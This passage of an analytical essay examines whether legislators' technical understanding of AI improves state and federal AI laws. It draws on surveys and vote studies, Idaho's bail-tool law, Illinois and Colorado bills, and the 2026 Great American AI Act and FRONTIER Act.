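Research on legislators trained in science and engineering addresses the question more directly. *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (Rutgers, 2024) describes a university project that starts from earlier findings that such legislators often champion evidence-based policies and that colleagues trust them for scientific information. If so, one chemist in a legislature could help many colleagues, as the legislators in Zelizer's experiments seem to have influenced their officemates.

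The Rutgers team planned to update a database of state legislators with scientific or health care backgrounds, and to track state AI bills and the evidence behind them. It would then send policy briefs to the scientifically trained legislators and follow the bills they sponsored, their committee work and their public statements.

The 2024 plan reports no results, and following the recipients would not by itself show that the briefs or their scientific training made a difference. Legislators with science degrees may sponsor more AI bills because they find the subject interesting. Sending the briefs to a random half of them first would help. Specialists who didn't know the sponsors could then rate each half's bills for errors such as circular definitions. Shields and Eje searched for scientifically trained legislators and found very few who knew AI, so a study of AI expertise itself would probably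 have too few people.

### Is knowledge the obstacle?

Legislators may understand AI well enough but want different things. The best evidence for this view comes from *How new issues become polarized*, in which Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combined a survey of state legislators with the histories of four state laws. They invited 7,355 legislators to take the survey in late 2021 and early 2022, and 129 from 44 states replied, fewer than 2% of those invited.

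Members of both parties mostly agreed on general statements. Sixty-five percent said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 96% supported managing AI carefully, which hardly anyone would oppose. They disagreed more about methods and particular uses:

| Share of legislators who | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| See AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern | 76% | 70% |
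| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Think the risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Think the risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |
| Think the risks of self-driving vehicles outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% |

Only about 43 Democrats replied, so the survey could easily have missed a party difference of 10 or 15 points. The gaps on regulation, policing and weapons are too large to attribute to the small sample. A Democrat and a Republican could know equally well how often facial recognition makes mistakes and still disagree about how much the police should use it.

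Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. This makes it harder to see technical knowledge as a neutral remedy for party conflict, because the parties disagree about whether to pay for it.

### Four state laws

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to regulate computer tools that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The original bill would have required proof that the tools were free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, and others doubted that anyone could check for it. The sponsor, a Republican, then emphasised that nobody could see how much weight a tool gave to each factor. Legislators removed the proof requirement, kept a duty to make the tools' documents public, and passed the bill unanimously.

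Technical understanding probably improved the bill by removing a test that officials might have been unable to apply. But the head of the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, was one of the main people behind the bill. The tools threatened these companies' business because they could let more defendants go free without paying bail. His objection to secret software was reasonable but also served his members. Legislators couldn't have settled whether to keep the bail system by learning more about the software.

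The change also makes the law's success hard to judge, because the law could achieve complete openness while biased tools stayed in use. Scholars also describe its aim differently. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues say in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* that Idaho prohibits algorithmic bias in sentencing and bail, although the legislature had removed the requirement to show that the tools were unbiased.

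The same year, Illinois passed a law requiring companies to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. The House committee heard no witnesses and held no debate, and members of both parties voted for the bill. In 2021 legislators proposed that companies relying only on AI to choose whom to interview in person should report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. This time a small group of Republicans voted against the bill. It was clearer about which harm it was meant to detect, which gave legislators something to disagree about.

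A vague bill can therefore be easier to pass than a precise one. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that vagueness may help advocates get a first law passed, though it can make the law harder to carry out. Better understanding could improve a bill's wording but also lose it votes, so the number of AI bills a legislature passes is a poor measure of how well its members understand AI.

Colorado offers the most suggestive evidence that experts can bridge party divisions. In 2021 the state debated a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing. Fourteen insurance and business representatives opposed it or wanted major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022 six academics supported a bill to restrict the use of facial recognition by police and public schools, and only two witnesses opposed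 it. That bill won more Republican votes, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

The academics may have persuaded some Republicans, but the two bills also differed in other ways. The insurance bill affected a well-organised industry with money at stake. The facial recognition bill mostly restricted public agencies, and one of the two opposing witnesses came from Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. In the survey, respondents from each party, on average, ranked academics second among seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social effects. This supports the view that academics helped, but it doesn't show how many votes they changed.

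Jacobson and colleagues also chose only laws that had passed, so they couldn't see whether party conflict or poor drafting had killed other bills.

### Who votes for AI bills?

Parinandi and colleagues examined 32 final votes on state AI bills from 2019 to 2022. They distinguished bills that protect consumers, for example against discrimination, from bills that mostly promote economic development. After controlling for ideology and other differences, they found that Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely to vote for the consumer bills. They found no clear party gap on the development bills.

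The 16-point drop was from 99.8% to 84%, so most Republicans still voted for the consumer bills. But bills usually reach a final vote only if party leaders expect them to pass. More serious conflict could have stopped other bills in committee, where this kind of study wouldn't find it.

They also found that members of the committee responsible for a consumer bill were roughly three or four percentage points more likely to vote for it, though the result was not statistically significant in every model. Expertise might explain this, since committee members hear more evidence than their colleagues. But members also often choose committees whose subjects they care about, and they may have helped write the bill.

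States with more college graduates or more professional legislatures weren't clearly more likely to adopt AI laws. This doesn't show that knowledge is useless, because neither factor measures what legislators know about AI, and adoption doesn't measure the quality of the laws. Higher unemployment and inflation were associated with fewer AI laws, perhaps because legislators feared that voters would resent attention to AI when jobs were scarce, but the study didn't test that explanation.

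Together, these studies suggest that party and interests influence whether legislators regulate and how strictly. They offer much less evidence about what happens before the vote, when someone chooses a threshold or defines "developer".

### Choices that experts can't make

*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) argues that AI regulation is too complex and disputed to treat mainly as a technical problem. It proposes a structured debate instead, in which policymakers would first agree on who takes part and under what rules, then discuss which effects on society matter, and finally make a decision for which someone is accountable. They would start from how an AI system might benefit people, to complement existing rules that focus on its risks.

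A hypothetical example based on Idaho's risk tools shows why debate is needed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 defendants would commit another crime if released. At a strict setting, the tool recommends holding 300 people, including 80 of the 100 who would reoffend. At a lenient setting, it recommends holding 100 people, including 50 who would reoffend. Switching from strict to lenient would free 200 more people, of whom 170 would commit no crime and 30 would.

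A statistician can estimate those numbers and may be able to build a tool that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, but statistical training can't settle whether 170 people's freedom is worth 30 more crimes. Legislators have to decide that, and the people who might go to jail or become victims have a good claim to be heard.

But deliberation can go wrong if its participants start from false claims. If the company had tested the tool only on defendants from another state, the figures of 170 and 30 might both be wrong, and even a fair and patient debate would produce a decision based on them. Someone has to check the figures before the debate begins. Well-funded companies can also send more people to a consultation than their critics can, so moving a question from an expert panel to a public debate doesn't remove their influence.

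Fourie's article offers a framework but doesn't test whether policymakers who use it make better decisions. His argument is strongest for disputes about which harms or benefits matter. It is weaker for questions such as whether a developer has counted its training compute correctly, because debate can't replace an audit.

### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act seems a good test of technical expertise in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released the 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. Several parts address problems that a technically literate legislator would recognise.

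A proposed federal bill would treat building an AI model differently from using one. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) explains that the bill would override state laws on AI models for three years but keep those on how people use or deploy AI. The distinction makes technical sense because a developer may release the same model in all 50 states, while a hospital uses it in only one.

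The boundary isn't always clear, though. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the federal rules would override parts of a California law on watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. A developer may have to build the watermark into its system, but the watermark is useful only once somebody shares the content. Courts would have to decide where the boundary lies in many similar cases, and Obernolte's degree would not help them do so.

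The draft also addresses the weakness of test results that companies produce themselves. It would have outside organisations audit the largest developers, twice a year according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). FedScoop reports that the draft would also authorise $100 million a year for three years for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI systems. It also reports that the draft would set up a programme for public and private laboratories to test these systems together. These provisions would give the government some capacity to check companies' claims if Congress later supplied the money and the centre could hire the staff.

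Legislators who understand AI can recognize a measure's flaws and still lack a better one. The FRONTIER Act, the bill that now contains the package's main safety rules, uses a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Obernolte presumably knows that training compute is an imperfect sign of danger. He may have kept this measure because developers can calculate it before training begins and several states already use it.

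### Critics and rivals

Most published criticism of the draft is about who should govern AI. MeriTalk quotes the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, who opposed any attempt to stop states from protecting workers. The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that states would be unable to respond to new harms. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the override in court against state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also mentions an objection to the safety rules, from a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

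The other side of the dispute wants uniform rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that conflicting state rules could be especially expensive for small businesses. EPIC's director replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections. The two panelists could agree on every technical fact about AI and still disagree about this.

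Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah and former technology sales manager at Google, is a useful comparison with Obernolte. His state bill used the same 10^26 threshold and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called the bill "unfixable", and it failed in the state senate. Fiefia signed the letter against the three-year override, and he calls three years "a lifetime in AI". He and Obernolte belong to the same party and support similar duties for developers, but disagree about whether Utah should be allowed to impose them.

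Neither the original package nor its safety rules had become law by early December 2026. The authors split the draft so that different committees could consider it, and eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July. None of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The authors introduced the FRONTIER Act separately on 23 July, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

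In the November elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was by then rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte. Her version would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte, the sponsor with the AI degree, had not agreed to the changes, including the new technical requirements.

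Frank Pallone, who sees no need to use AI to regulate it, is likely to become chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee in January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). The election has probably changed the bill's prospects more than any briefing could.

Even if the FRONTIER Act passed and worked well, that wouldn't show that Obernolte's training was responsible. Trahan, congressional staff and outside advisers also shaped the text, and we can't know what they would have written without him. His colleagues may have let him lead on AI because of his degree, or because he is a Republican from California who wants national rules. A failure would be just as hard to interpret, because party politics can defeat a well-drafted bill.

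Researchers could learn more by comparing many bills. They could ask specialists to check each bill for technical errors without seeing the sponsors' names, then follow the enacted laws for several years to see whether officials could apply them. The study would still have to account for the help legislators get, because a sponsor who knows little about AI may have a knowledgeable aide.

### When does understanding help?

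A legislature can probably pass a good law without every member understanding the technology, since members can rely on staff, regulators and colleagues for much of that understanding. But someone involved in the drafting needs it, at least when the rule depends on a technical measure, because well-meaning drafters can still set a threshold that covers the wrong models.

Another possibility is that politicians use technical knowledge mainly to defend what they already want, though this can't be the whole explanation. The bail insurers in Idaho used it in a similar way, and the Danish politicians misread figures that challenged their views, so more evidence doesn't always help. But Brazilian mayors adopted tax reminder letters after hearing that they worked, and Pakistani officials trained in statistics recommended more money for policies that experiments supported.

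The evidence fits better with the more limited claim that understanding helps when the people who have it also have a reason to use it. The Brazilian mayors could raise money at little cost by following the research. Idaho's legislators could make their bill easier to apply and also win more votes. When the facts support an unwelcome decision, understanding them may just help a politician justify avoiding it.

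This claim is tentative because none of the evidence links what legislators learned about AI to what their laws achieved. Researchers could test it by checking whether a technical briefing improves a definition of "safety incident" more than it changes votes on whether Congress may override the states. The briefing should have more effect on the definition, because few legislators have anything to lose from a clearer one.
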